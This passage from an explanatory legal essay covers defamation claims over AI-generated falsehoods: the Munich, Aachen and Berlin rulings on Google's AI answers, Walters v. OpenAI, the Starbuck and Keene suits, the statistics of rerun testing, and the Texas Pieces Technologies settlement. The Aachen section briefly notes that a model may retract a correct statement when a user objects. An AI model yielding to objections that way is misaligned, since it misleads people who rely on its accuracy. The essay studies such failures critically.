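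On 2 February the publishers complained by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were very different and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts.

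Google argued in court that it had only displayed other people's information, and that the complaint had not explained why most of the statements were false. The court disagreed. It treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they drew conclusions that were not in any of the linked pages. It also held that Google could have checked them, at least by comparing each overview with the pages behind it. Google had not done this even after the publishers complained. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains.

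Google also argued that users know to check AI answers against the links. The court replied that the overview read like a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable.

The court ruled on each accusation separately.

| Accusation | Did the court ban it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The publishers use scams or dubious practices, or have a reputation for doing so | Yes | This was an opinion, but it relied on a false connection with other firms. |
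| They have links with the firms named in the overviews | Yes | The sworn statement denied it, and Google offered no real evidence. |
| They lure customers into "subscription traps" | Yes | Customer reviews complained about service, not about subscriptions bought unknowingly. |
| The parent company cites phone calls that never happened, or sends unexpected bills after such calls | Yes | The accusation came from the article about a different company. |
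| They demand payment twice, change names to avoid identification, withhold paid digital content and ignore customers | Yes | These damaging claims were for Google to prove, and it had not done so. |
| They work with a particular debt collector | No | This was not damaging enough to require proof from Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | No | Neither overview contained this statement, although readers might have inferred it. |

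The publishers might have won on the debt collector claim if their sworn statement had covered it, which is a good reason to check every claim, not just the worst ones. The last refusal shows why it is better to quote what the system wrote than to describe what a reader might conclude from it.

The judgment doesn't give the total number of searches, so we can't calculate a rate from the three saved overviews. It also doesn't mention any control names. Searching for other publishers' names with the word "scam" could have shown whether the query alone was enough to produce a "Yes". The court didn't need this test, because it could decide the case from the saved overviews and their sources.

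The ruling has clear limits. The claimants were companies, so the court applied a business's right to protect its reputation, and data protection law did not apply. The ruling also came from interim proceedings, in which German courts decide quickly on evidence such as sworn statements, without a full trial. Google told Reuters that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the case as on appeal in mid-June. The *Germany* entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation lists the injunction as in force and gives no appeal ruling.

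### Other German rulings

On 24 September 2026, a court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling (case 8 O 268/26). This time the claimant was a person, a former chief physician. A colleague had searched for his name with the word "Freistellung", which here means suspension from work. Google's AI Mode, which answers questions at greater length than an overview, attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits to him. All of these concerned another former professor, according to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026).

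The doctor wrote to Google on 28 August, the day he learned of the answer, and Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter on 15 September did not help either, and searches with additional terms produced similar texts. The court then banned three versions of the text in another interim order. The court had a sworn statement from the doctor, and the judges themselves knew that the criminal case had been against someone else. The order came less than four weeks after the colleague's discovery.

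The Berlin court took a different approach on 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment. A company from a perfume group objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its products. The court refused to ban the answers because it reasoned that the search operator did not control their content and provided only the technical means to present other people's information.

*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the intellectual property firm Grünecker, treats the two rulings as markedly different views of a search operator's role and considers the Berlin approach arguably closer to how AI search works in practice. SKW Schwarz, another law firm, sees a common principle in the rulings, that a provider is liable when an answer appears to be its own statement.

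The facts may explain much of the difference. The Berlin answers summarised comparisons that other websites had made, while the Munich overviews contained accusations against the publishers that no linked page made. The cases also involved different laws, and using a trademark in the legal sense requires active conduct and control over the use. Whitlock's position would be closer to the Munich case, because the source does not contain the accusation against her.

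Other German courts have reached related conclusions, as Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false overview under competition law, but dismissed the case because it did not consider the overview false. That month, a Hamburg court applied the law on personal reputation to a chatbot's invented statement. In May 2026, the appeal court in Hamm held a clinic liable for its website chatbot under unfair-competition law. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle some of these questions nationwide.

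### Why reruns don't recreate last year's system

A rerun tests the current system, which may use a different model from the one that wrote the original summary. For example, Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory* reports that Google's AI Overviews used Gemini 2 in Oumi's first test and Gemini 3 in the second, four months later.

The web changes too, so the original search results no longer exist. The page that caused the error may have disappeared, or newspapers may have reported on the complaint. If an article says that an AI system falsely accused Whitlock of theft, a search tool may use it to correct the error, or may repeat the accusation without the word "falsely".

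Rerunning a query may produce a different answer, even on the same day. The Berlin court noted that the system generates new text for every query, so nobody can reliably repeat an answer. Jetstream Security mentions conflicting answers within seconds.

Runs from a year later are therefore weak evidence of the original rate, whether the later rate is high or low. But if the accusation still appears, Whitlock's account becomes more believable, because a later version of the same product makes the same error.

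Testing works best when the first set is run within days of the original output and repeated regularly. If the accusation appears in 12 of 40 runs in the first week, 11 in the second and none in the third, the maker probably changed something between the second and third tests. A single test in the fourth week would have missed both the accusation and the change.

A dispute can continue after a false statement disappears. In the Munich case, Google said that a machine-learning revision had removed the overviews. The court still granted the injunction because Google had not made a binding promise not to repeat the accusations, and its system might generate them again.

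### How these tests go wrong

**Leading prompts.** A tester who asks a loaded question such as "Why was Dana Whitlock accused of stealing?" learns little about what a reader sees after asking for a summary. Leading questions can still be worth testing because real users ask them, but the tester should report the results separately from those for neutral requests. If the product itself suggests the loaded word, as in Munich, the evidence should include a screenshot of the suggestion.

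Earlier messages can also lead the system toward an answer. If Whitlock has spent an hour discussing the accusation with a chatbot, its next answer about her is not a fair test.

Either side can get the result it wants by running the test often enough and showing only the screenshots that support its case. If 1% of a system's summaries falsely accuse the person, someone who repeats the request 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one accusation. A screenshot of that summary proves that the system can make the error, but doesn't show how often it does.

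A maker can do the same in reverse. If the true rate is 10% and the maker runs five batches of ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one batch contains no accusations, and the maker could publish only that batch. Both sides should therefore keep all their outputs and report the total number of runs.

Whitlock might ask the chatbot how many users it has shown the allegations to. A chatbot normally has no access to its maker's logs, so any number it gives is probably invented. The figure of 2.8 million users in Starbuck v. Google raises this problem. An apology or a denial from the chatbot is no better as evidence, because it is also generated text.

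The Aachen court came close to relying on this kind of answer. It said that Google would have discovered the error if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. That may be true, but a model may also retract a correct statement when a user objects to it. To check for this, a tester could also object to several true statements and count how often the model retracts them. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, avoids this problem because an objection doesn't change the sources.

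## What each kind of evidence can prove in a defamation claim

If Whitlock sued, she could offer the saved summary, her evidence that the allegation is false, and the results of her reruns. The maker could offer its 2% rate. The law varies by country and US state, but a claim usually requires a false and damaging statement about the claimant, publication to at least one other person, fault by the publisher, and harm.

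In the US, the degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, actual malice doesn't require ill will. The Supreme Court created this standard for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to public figures.

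| What Whitlock has to show | What a general invention rate contributes | What could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | Almost nothing, since an unsupported statement can be true | Sworn statements from the club's chair and the accountant |
| It is about her | Nothing | Her name and club in the saved summary |
| Someone else received it | Little, unless the rate is for this accusation and the maker knows how many people asked | The reader's testimony or the maker's logs |
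| The maker was at fault | Some evidence of the risks it knew about and of how it compares with rivals | Her complaint and records of what the maker's staff did about it |
| It harmed her | Nothing | A withdrawn job offer, or neighbours who believed the allegation |

The saved text does not always show whom a statement is about. If the summary had mentioned only "the club's former treasurer", Whitlock would need to show that some readers knew who that was. If the system had confused her with a different Dana Whitlock who had stolen from a club, the system's maker might argue that the statement was true of the other woman. But anyone who read it in a summary about the football club would have thought it was about the treasurer.

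### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. Walters hosts two national radio programmes on gun rights. His friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint.

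OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) sets out what happened on 3 May 2023:

1. Riehl pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary.
2. In a new session he supplied only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents on the internet.
3. He entered the link again. This time ChatGPT produced a summary of a lawsuit accusing an unnamed treasurer of embezzling from the foundation.
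4. He asked again, and the output named Walters as the defendant.
5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT invented one.

ChatGPT later produced the full text of a complaint in this imaginary case, according to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025).

ChatGPT made no mistake in the first session, the only one in which it had a source to summarise. The court would therefore have learned almost nothing about the accusation from a leaderboard rate for summaries of supplied documents. The relevant rate would have been how often ChatGPT invented the contents of a document it could not open, which OpenAI's brief does not give.

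Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the decision, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), lists three separate grounds.

**Meaning.** The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT's output had included warnings that it could not open the link and that its training data ended before the date of the lawsuit. OpenAI had also warned users about errors, and Riehl had seen invented content in ChatGPT's output before. He admitted that after about an hour and a half of further research, he knew the output was false.

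**Fault.** Walters didn't show negligence, because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. The judge also classed him as a public figure on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice, a higher standard that he couldn't meet without evidence of negligence.

**Damages.** Walters testified under oath before trial that the output had not harmed him. He also had not asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before someone can seek punitive damages for defamation.

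The evidence on Riehl's belief was less one-sided than the ruling suggests, and no invention rate could show whether he believed the output. Walters's lawyer quoted Riehl's testimony that the output was "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl's business partner also thought the accusation could be true. Riehl testified that he learned it was false only when he called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation. OpenAI quoted other parts of the same testimony, in which Riehl said he knew at once that something was wrong because Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer.

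OpenAI also pointed out that Riehl and Walters entered the same requests again the next day and did not get the accusation again. This is weak evidence that the error was a one-off, since a few reruns can easily miss a recurring error. The reruns also could not change what Riehl had already read.

Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, considers the case worth revisiting partly for what it left unresolved. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the lawsuit terrible and thinks its weakness limits what anyone can learn from it. Only one person read the claim about Walters, and that person checked it. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no harm. But Whitlock's reader might have believed the summary and repeated it to other parents.

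### Disclaimers

OpenAI argued that, given its warnings, no reasonable person would read the output as a statement of fact. It had warned users below the text box that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, and had told them in its terms of use to check the output. The company cited earlier cases in which cautious wording had made a statement less likely to count as defamatory.

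Walters replied that most of those cases concerned opinions or predictions, whereas ChatGPT had presented the accusation as fact and added only a general warning. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true and then tells it. He also cited a Georgia case in which calling a book a novel did not protect its author, because readers could still recognise a real person and believe what the book said about her.

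A commentary from AEI, a US think tank, points out that OpenAI's argument requires users to treat ChatGPT's output as fiction for the purposes of defamation law. This position is hard to reconcile with selling ChatGPT as a research tool. Goldman notes that if such disclaimers prevent liability, lawsuits over AI hallucinations will fail.

Either a low or a high invention rate can weaken a maker's defense. If 98% of its summaries contain nothing invented, readers have good reason to believe the next one, despite a warning at the bottom of the screen. A maker that advertises its system's accuracy will therefore find it harder to argue that nobody should have believed it. A high rate would make the warning more convincing, but it would also raise the question of why the maker released the product.

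Riehl also had unusual reasons to doubt the result, since ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't read the document and he knew enough about the people involved to be suspicious. Whitlock's reader gave the system an article that it could read, and people often ask for a summary because they don't plan to read the original. A court could reasonably give the same disclaimer less weight in Whitlock's case.

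### Starbuck v. Google and the 2.8 million users

The activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs dated between 14 August and 17 October that year. He alleges that they contained false statements that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. The earliest output came from a chatbot called Gemma and cited news articles that did not exist. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements are true.

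Google asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs. His lawyers' answer included a figure from Google's AI. *Complaint* alleges that the AI "admits" it gave false information about him to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users".

On 24 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss any part of the case. At this stage neither side has to present evidence. The court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether the claim could succeed. Delaware requires only that success be possible (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*), while federal courts apply a stricter test and require that it be plausible.

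Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the AI's figure of 2.8 million people while arguing that the AI routinely made things up about him. Rejecting the figure would have meant drawing an inference in Google's favour, which the court can't do on a motion to dismiss. Judge Adams found it possible that the AI tracked its users, that it had counted correctly and that Starbuck had not manipulated the answer, and inferred that at least some of the 2.8 million people had received the 22 outputs.

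The figure would probably do much worse at trial. The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), doubts that an AI's statements about the facts count as admissions by its maker, or even as evidence. A chatbot normally can't see its maker's usage records, and Starbuck's own complaint gives a reason to distrust such output. In 2023, Google's earlier chatbot Bard generated a statement that Google had apologised to him. He alleges that no apology had taken place, yet his case depends on the AI being right about its users.

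The number is also suspiciously large. Google announced in 2025 that its Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly users. The figure equals about one in 140 of them, which is a lot of people to have asked about one activist and received a false answer. It might cover several products over several years, but the quoted sentence gives no counting method.

Even an accurate count would not prove publication of each statement. Someone who read a false claim about Starbuck's politics did not necessarily see the claim about a criminal conviction. Google's logs could show how many accounts received each of the 22 outputs and whether any belonged to Starbuck or people working for him.

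Starbuck has better leads than the 2.8 million. He alleges that in 2025 a woman asked him about assault allegations she had seen in a Google AI answer, and that another person believed he had joined the riot. He also alleges that his children and colleagues received false statements. His lawyer acknowledged in court that the two people who approached him would eventually have to give their names and testify. Adams warned that it could be hard to prove who received the outputs.

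Volokh distinguishes people the outputs might have deceived from people who already knew about the problem and were investigating it. A colleague who queried Google's AI only to see what it would invent next would be in much the same position as Riehl. Delaware law doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement, but showing that it reached a reader who knew it was false is poor evidence of harm.

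Surviving a motion to dismiss is weak evidence that a claimant will win. Walters also survived one in January 2024, when the Superior Court of Gwinnett County let his case continue in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, without giving detailed reasons. He lost 16 months later, after both sides had gathered evidence. In the Delaware case, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory, but only for the purposes of its motion, so the ruling does not settle that question.

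### What a complaint to the maker proves

A general invention rate shows that a maker knew its system made mistakes. A complaint can show that it knew about a particular mistake. Walters never contacted OpenAI before he sued, but Starbuck alleges that he warned Google several times:

- On 13 December 2023 he complained on X about Bard and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day to help.
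- On 22 February 2024 he posted again. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help and had resigned.
- On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

All 22 outputs came after the second letter, but the letters' contents matter far more than their number. Adams had seen neither letter and accepted that they might have identified the same false statements. If they did, and the people responsible took no action, the letters could be strong evidence of actual malice. If they mentioned only Bard's claim that Starbuck supported a white supremacist, Google would not have learned from them that he had no conviction for assault.

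The latest of these US rulings came in September 2026, when Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of James Keene's suit against Google continue, according to Bot Mutiny. Keene, a self-described former FBI operative, is suing over Google's AI Overviews. He counts as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. Google pointed to its warning that AI "may include mistakes", but the judge found that the two sides disagreed about whether the warning had appeared.

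Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He alleges that he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error" by its AI. He also alleges that overviews continued to contain false statements about him for more than a year.

| Date of overview | What it allegedly stated | Would the 2025 complaints have shown Google that this was false? |
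|---|---|---|
| 24–30 May 2025 | Keene was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women | Only for overviews after his first complaint |
| 15 June 2026 | He was serving a life sentence without parole | Probably, as this repeats the earlier claim |
| 8 July 2026 | He was a successful drug and gun dealer | Unclear |
| 27 September 2026 | He was a former drug-dealing "kingpin" | Unclear |
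| 28 September 2026 | He received a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons | Unclear |

Keene denies ever selling guns, facing weapons charges or being a drug kingpin. The June 2026 overview looks like his best evidence of fault because it repeats a claim for which Google had allegedly already apologised. The later statements concern different crimes. His earlier complaints might show that Google should have been more careful with his name, but they don't prove that anyone knew the later statements were false.

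He also names people he says saw the same or similar results, which makes his case on publication stronger than Starbuck's. His allegation that the overviews were "accessible to tens of millions of users daily" adds little, because most of those users never searched for him. Google had not yet responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it in mid-October.

Whitlock's complaint could strengthen a claim over later summaries, but it can't prove what the maker knew when the first reader saw the allegation, because nobody had complained yet.

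### Was it negligent to release the system?

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. The ABA Journal reports his argument that a "prudent man" would not have done so. Cason replied that this "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence". Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If knowing that errors happen were enough to prove negligence, any developer running a language model would be liable for every false statement it made about a person, whatever the developer did to prevent them.

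Whitlock could use the maker's 2% rate to show that the maker expected errors, but a careful maker would also expect some. To prove negligence, she would need to show that the maker should have prevented more of them.

In Georgia, the standard of care in defamation depends heavily on what others in the same profession do, and claimants normally prove it through an expert. OpenAI's expert, the computer scientist Christopher White, described how the company trained its models on large amounts of data and refined them with human feedback. He stated that every major language model could hallucinate, and he considered it nearly impossible to predict and prevent every such error. Walters offered no expert, so the judge accepted White's evidence unchallenged. Thyagarajan (2025), in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, quotes the finding that OpenAI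 had taken reasonable care by working to reduce errors and warning users about them.

White's evidence was mostly about OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. OpenAI's brief quotes him saying that its models did well on various benchmarks, but it quotes no rate of false accusations, which an expert for the claimant could have measured.

Suppose Whitlock's expert gives the maker's system and four rival systems the same 3,000 local news reports about resignations and audits. If the maker's system invents 30 accusations and each rival invents between two and five, other developers evidently know how to avoid most of these errors. If all five systems invent about 30, the maker can argue that its product meets the industry standard. The expert would have to test the versions available when the system wrote the Whitlock summary, because better results from newer models wouldn't show that the maker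 was careless at the time.

Goldman sees a problem with relying on industry practice. A company as large as OpenAI largely sets the standard for its industry, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies may not. An industry can also be too slow to adopt a precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though the industry had not generally adopted them. The case was not about defamation, but it shows that following industry practice isn't always a complete defence.

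Whitlock could also argue that the maker could have used a safer design but didn't. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh compares this kind of claim to a lawsuit over a defectively designed product. The claim would then depend on whether a practical change would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost.

In the hypothetical example of ten million summaries, 500 contained a damaging invention about a person. As a rough estimate, checking all ten million would cost less than $400 at the price Liu and colleagues paid for Perplexity Decider. If that grader caught damaging inventions at the 68.5% rate it achieved for hallucinations in general, it would stop about 340 of the 500.

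The main drawback would be false alarms. If 95% of the ten million summaries were clean, the grader would wrongly flag about 300,000 of them at its false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The maker could have the system rewrite flagged summaries instead of withholding them, or check only summaries that accuse someone of wrongdoing. A court might well find that a reasonable maker would do this.

White argued that a developer can't feasibly check the accuracy of output as the system produces it. That argument is strong for open-ended questions but weaker for summaries of a supplied article, which software can check in a fraction of a second. But a grader from 2026 can't show what OpenAI should have used in 2023, and nobody has measured how many false accusations the grader would catch.

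### Why actual malice depends on the particular statement

A public figure has to prove actual malice, and evidence that a product was badly designed is not enough. OpenAI argued in its brief that actual malice requires awareness, at the time of publication, that the statement was probably false. No employee had seen the accusation against Walters before Riehl did. OpenAI also argued that Walters had to identify particular people at the company who had this awareness, and that a claim over computer output was "highly unlikely" ever to meet the standard.

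Walters found it hard to imagine a publisher more aware that it was spreading false information, because OpenAI warned its users about false output and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly said how little he trusted ChatGPT's answers. Walters also objected that OpenAI's position would let a company escape liability by building a machine that publishes without human review, since no employee would have known about the statement, however damaging it was.

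The court sided with OpenAI. A second commentary from AEI explains that knowing a system can make errors is different from knowing that a specific output is probably false. If 2% of summaries contain invented content, a maker who knows nothing else about a particular summary should expect it to contain none. The overall rate would have to be extremely high before the maker had reason to think that any given statement was probably false.

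The maker has more reason to doubt a statement if it knows the statement is an accusation that is absent from the source. Suppose a test of 10,000 summaries finds five such accusations, and all five are false. A randomly chosen summary has only a 0.05% chance of containing a false accusation, but an accusation that is absent from its source is very likely to be false. Whitlock would have much better evidence of recklessness than the 2% rate if the maker's software had flagged the sentence about her as an unsupported accusation and an employee had let the system display it anyway.

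This gives makers a reason not to check their summaries, because a maker that never checks never learns which ones are probably false. US law only partly removes that incentive. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court held that failing to investigate is not enough for actual malice, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can be. Turning off a working check so that staff would not see its warnings might count as deliberate avoidance, but never building a check probably would not.

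The Starbuck complaint quotes output from Google's AI claiming that its developers deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams allowed this allegation at the pleading stage for the same reason as the user figure, and Volokh considers both red herrings. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Google publicly responded to the lawsuit by saying that hallucinations are a known problem that it discloses.

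Volokh takes the allegations about notice more seriously, particularly the claim that Google's executives and lawyers knew about the false statements and let them continue. In his 2023 article, he proposed that AI companies should have to block a particular false statement once someone has told them about it. This duty would be much narrower than preventing every hallucination, but it would still require some technical work because a system can word the same accusation in many ways.

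It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. In an ordinary newspaper case, the claimant must prove actual malice by the people responsible for publishing the statement. Adams noted that little case law applies this rule to AI. Google argued that a letter to its lawyers did not show what its engineers knew, but the judge would not assume, without evidence, that the legal department had no responsibility for the AI's output.

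Goldman reads the Walters ruling as implying that any effort to reduce hallucinations rules out actual malice. That would be a poor rule for cases like Keene's. A company could halve its overall invention rate and still knowingly leave one false murder accusation online. The lower rate would be good evidence of general care, but it wouldn't show what the company believed about that accusation.

### Harm in the US and England

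Walters hoped the court would presume harm, because US law sometimes does so for serious accusations, such as accusations of a crime. His own admission defeated this argument. He had also written to friends about the "massive publicity" the case had brought him.

When a false statement concerns a matter of public interest, even a private person in the US must prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages. Walters argued that his case was a private matter because only one person had received the accusation, but the court disagreed. Whitlock would have a better argument that her case is private, since few people outside the club care about its accounts, but if that argument failed, she would have to prove actual harm.

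Other claimants have alleged more concrete losses. The energy company Wolf River Electric alleges that customers left after seeing false AI output, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Search Engine Journal reports that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac blamed a cancelled concert on an AI Overview in the lawsuit he has since ended. In cases like these, the claimant can ask the customer or the concert organiser what they read and why they changed their minds, which can't be learned from an invention rate.

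A plaintiff does not always have to prove financial loss. Google argued that Starbuck had to plead damage under the law of Tennessee, where he lives. Adams found that emotional distress was enough under that law and accepted Starbuck's account of fearing an attack on his family. At trial he would still have to connect that fear to the 22 outputs, which may be difficult because he has a history of receiving death threats.

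The test is different in England, where a statement is defamatory under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 only if its publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A business has to show serious financial loss. Distress alone is not enough, because the test concerns what other people think of the claimant.

The UK Supreme Court explained the serious harm test in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019). Bruno Lachaux had sued over newspaper articles that reported his former wife's allegations against him, and the newspapers argued that he had not proved serious harm. The court agreed that a serious accusation is not enough by itself and that judges must look at its actual or likely effects. But it allowed judges to infer those effects from the circumstances. Lachaux won because the articles contained grave allegations and had many readers, including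 at least one person who knew him and probably others who knew him or would later meet him.

Walters would probably have failed this test, since the only person known to have read the claim about him checked it and concluded that it was false. Whitlock could have a stronger case, even with a small audience. If the maker's logs show that about 60 people saw the accusation, and some of them have children at the club, a judge might infer serious harm even if none of them testifies. The evidence would be much weaker if all 60 were strangers in another country who forgot her name the next day.

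If Whitlock passed that test, English law would require the maker to prove that the allegation was true, and she would not normally have to prove negligence. Evidence like White's, about how hard a company had worked to reduce hallucinations, would therefore matter much less than it did in Georgia.

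## When the rate itself is advertised, regulated or offered to a court

The maker of the system in the Whitlock case published its 2% rate because a low number helps sell the product. If the number is wrong, buyers may have their own complaint, even if no summary harmed anyone. Regulators and judges may also have to decide how far to rely on a published rate.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes for hospitals. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had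 by then generated more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated the company under the state's consumer protection law. His office alleged that the rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. The two sides settled, and in late August 2024 the state asked a district court to approve the agreement, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

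The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the agreement imposes none. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* lists what Pieces must do for the next five years. If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must clearly explain what the figure means and how the figure was calculated. It must also tell customers the kinds of data and models it used to train its products, the products' purpose, their known limitations and risks, and the misuses that make errors more likely. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can have an outside auditor substantiate a figure instead of explaining it in the advertisement.

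Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which does not mention safety. It also pointed out that no industry-wide system exists for classifying the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries, so it used an "independently developed" one. The case was settled, so no court decided whether the advertised rates were true.

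The lack of a common standard is a fair point, but also a good reason to require the disclosures. Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations in 0.65% of the sentences in GPT-4's notes, or about 650 per 100,000. Pieces claimed a severe hallucination rate at least 650 times lower. Its system may have been much better, its definition of "severe" may have been much narrower, or it may have counted something other than sentences. A hospital would need to know the definition and the method to tell which.

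The number of severe hallucinations a rate allows depends heavily on its unit. If the claimed rate was one per 100,000 summaries, the 5.4 million summaries would contain up to 54 severe hallucinations. If it was one per 100,000 claims, and each summary made 20 claims, they would contain up to 1,080.

### Testing a rate of one in 100,000

The calculation for the control names also shows how many summaries a company has to check to support a claim this low. If it finds no severe errors in *n* summaries, *n* has to be large enough that a true rate of one in 100,000 would give that result only 5% of the time:

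*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 299,600.

Dividing 3 by the claimed rate gives roughly the number of clean summaries needed, which here is 300,000. A claim of under 2% needs only about 150.

The company needs a larger test if it finds any errors.

| Severe errors found | Summaries needed to support "under 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

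The company should choose the size of the test in advance. If it adds summaries every time it finds an error and stops as soon as the result looks good enough, the chance of wrongly supporting the claim rises above 5%. All the summaries should come from one version of the system.

One person spending ten minutes on each summary would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to check 300,000 of them. A program could do most of this checking. If Perplexity Decider did as well on clinical summaries as it did in the test by Liu and colleagues, a company would have to run about 437,000 summaries through it to make up for the errors it missed, which would cost about $15. A company with millions of summaries could manage this, even though people would then have to spend about 1,200 hours reading the roughly 14,000 summaries flagged by mistake, at five minutes each.

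The harder problem is finding out how many severe errors the grader misses. If they really occur once in 100,000 summaries, a random sample of any practical size will contain almost none, so the company can't measure the grader's sensitivity on natural examples. It could insert severe errors into clean summaries and count how many the grader catches, but a real invention may fit the rest of the summary better than a planted one and be harder to spot. A company that reports a rate this low should therefore publish the number of summaries, the number of errors and the evidence of its grader's accuracy.

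The Texas case was about what Pieces told hospitals. A similar case against the maker of the system in the Whitlock example might force the company to correct its advertising, but the false statement about her would be a separate matter.

### Statistical accuracy and accurate personal data

Data protection law covers the statement about Whitlock more directly. The Munich publishers could not rely on it because they were companies, but she is a person. The UK regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of accuracy that are easy to confuse.

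Statistical accuracy is how often an AI system gives the right answer, whereas the law's accuracy principle concerns information about a particular person. An organisation must take all reasonable steps to make sure such information is not "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", and must correct or delete it without undue delay where necessary.

A system can therefore have a low invention rate and still produce inaccurate personal data. Even if the maker is right that 2% of its summaries contain invented content, the sentence about allegations against Whitlock is still false. The ICO also explains that a system can comply with the accuracy principle without being right every time.

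The ICO's reason is that many AI outputs are guesses, such as a program's prediction of which of a shop's customers have children. The ICO advises organisations to label such predictions as guesses in their records and to note which system made them. This reasoning does not work well for the Whitlock summary, which stated that allegations existed without marking this as a guess. A general warning below the text box might help the maker, but it doesn't show the reader which sentence to doubt.

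A measured rate still has some use under these rules. The ICO tells organisations to test a supplier's accuracy claims before buying a system, keep monitoring accuracy afterwards, and check more often when an error could seriously affect someone. It also warns that an overall figure is usually not very informative and recommends measuring different kinds of error separately. A maker that separately measured invented accusations would have better evidence that it took reasonable steps than one with only an overall rate.

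The ICO later applied the distinction to chatbots and similar systems. Its *Generative AI third call for evidence* explains that the statistical accuracy a model needs depends on how people will use it. A tool for summarising news cannot invent people the way a tool for writing fiction can. The regulator also wanted developers to state how accurate an application is and what it is for, and suggested labelling the output or attaching confidence scores. Developers and others objected to a related proposal on training data because they could not check whether all the personal information in the data was true, according to the ICO's *accuracy of training data and model outputs*. The 2023 guidance has been under review since a new UK data law passed in June 2025, so its details may change.

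### European complaints about invented facts

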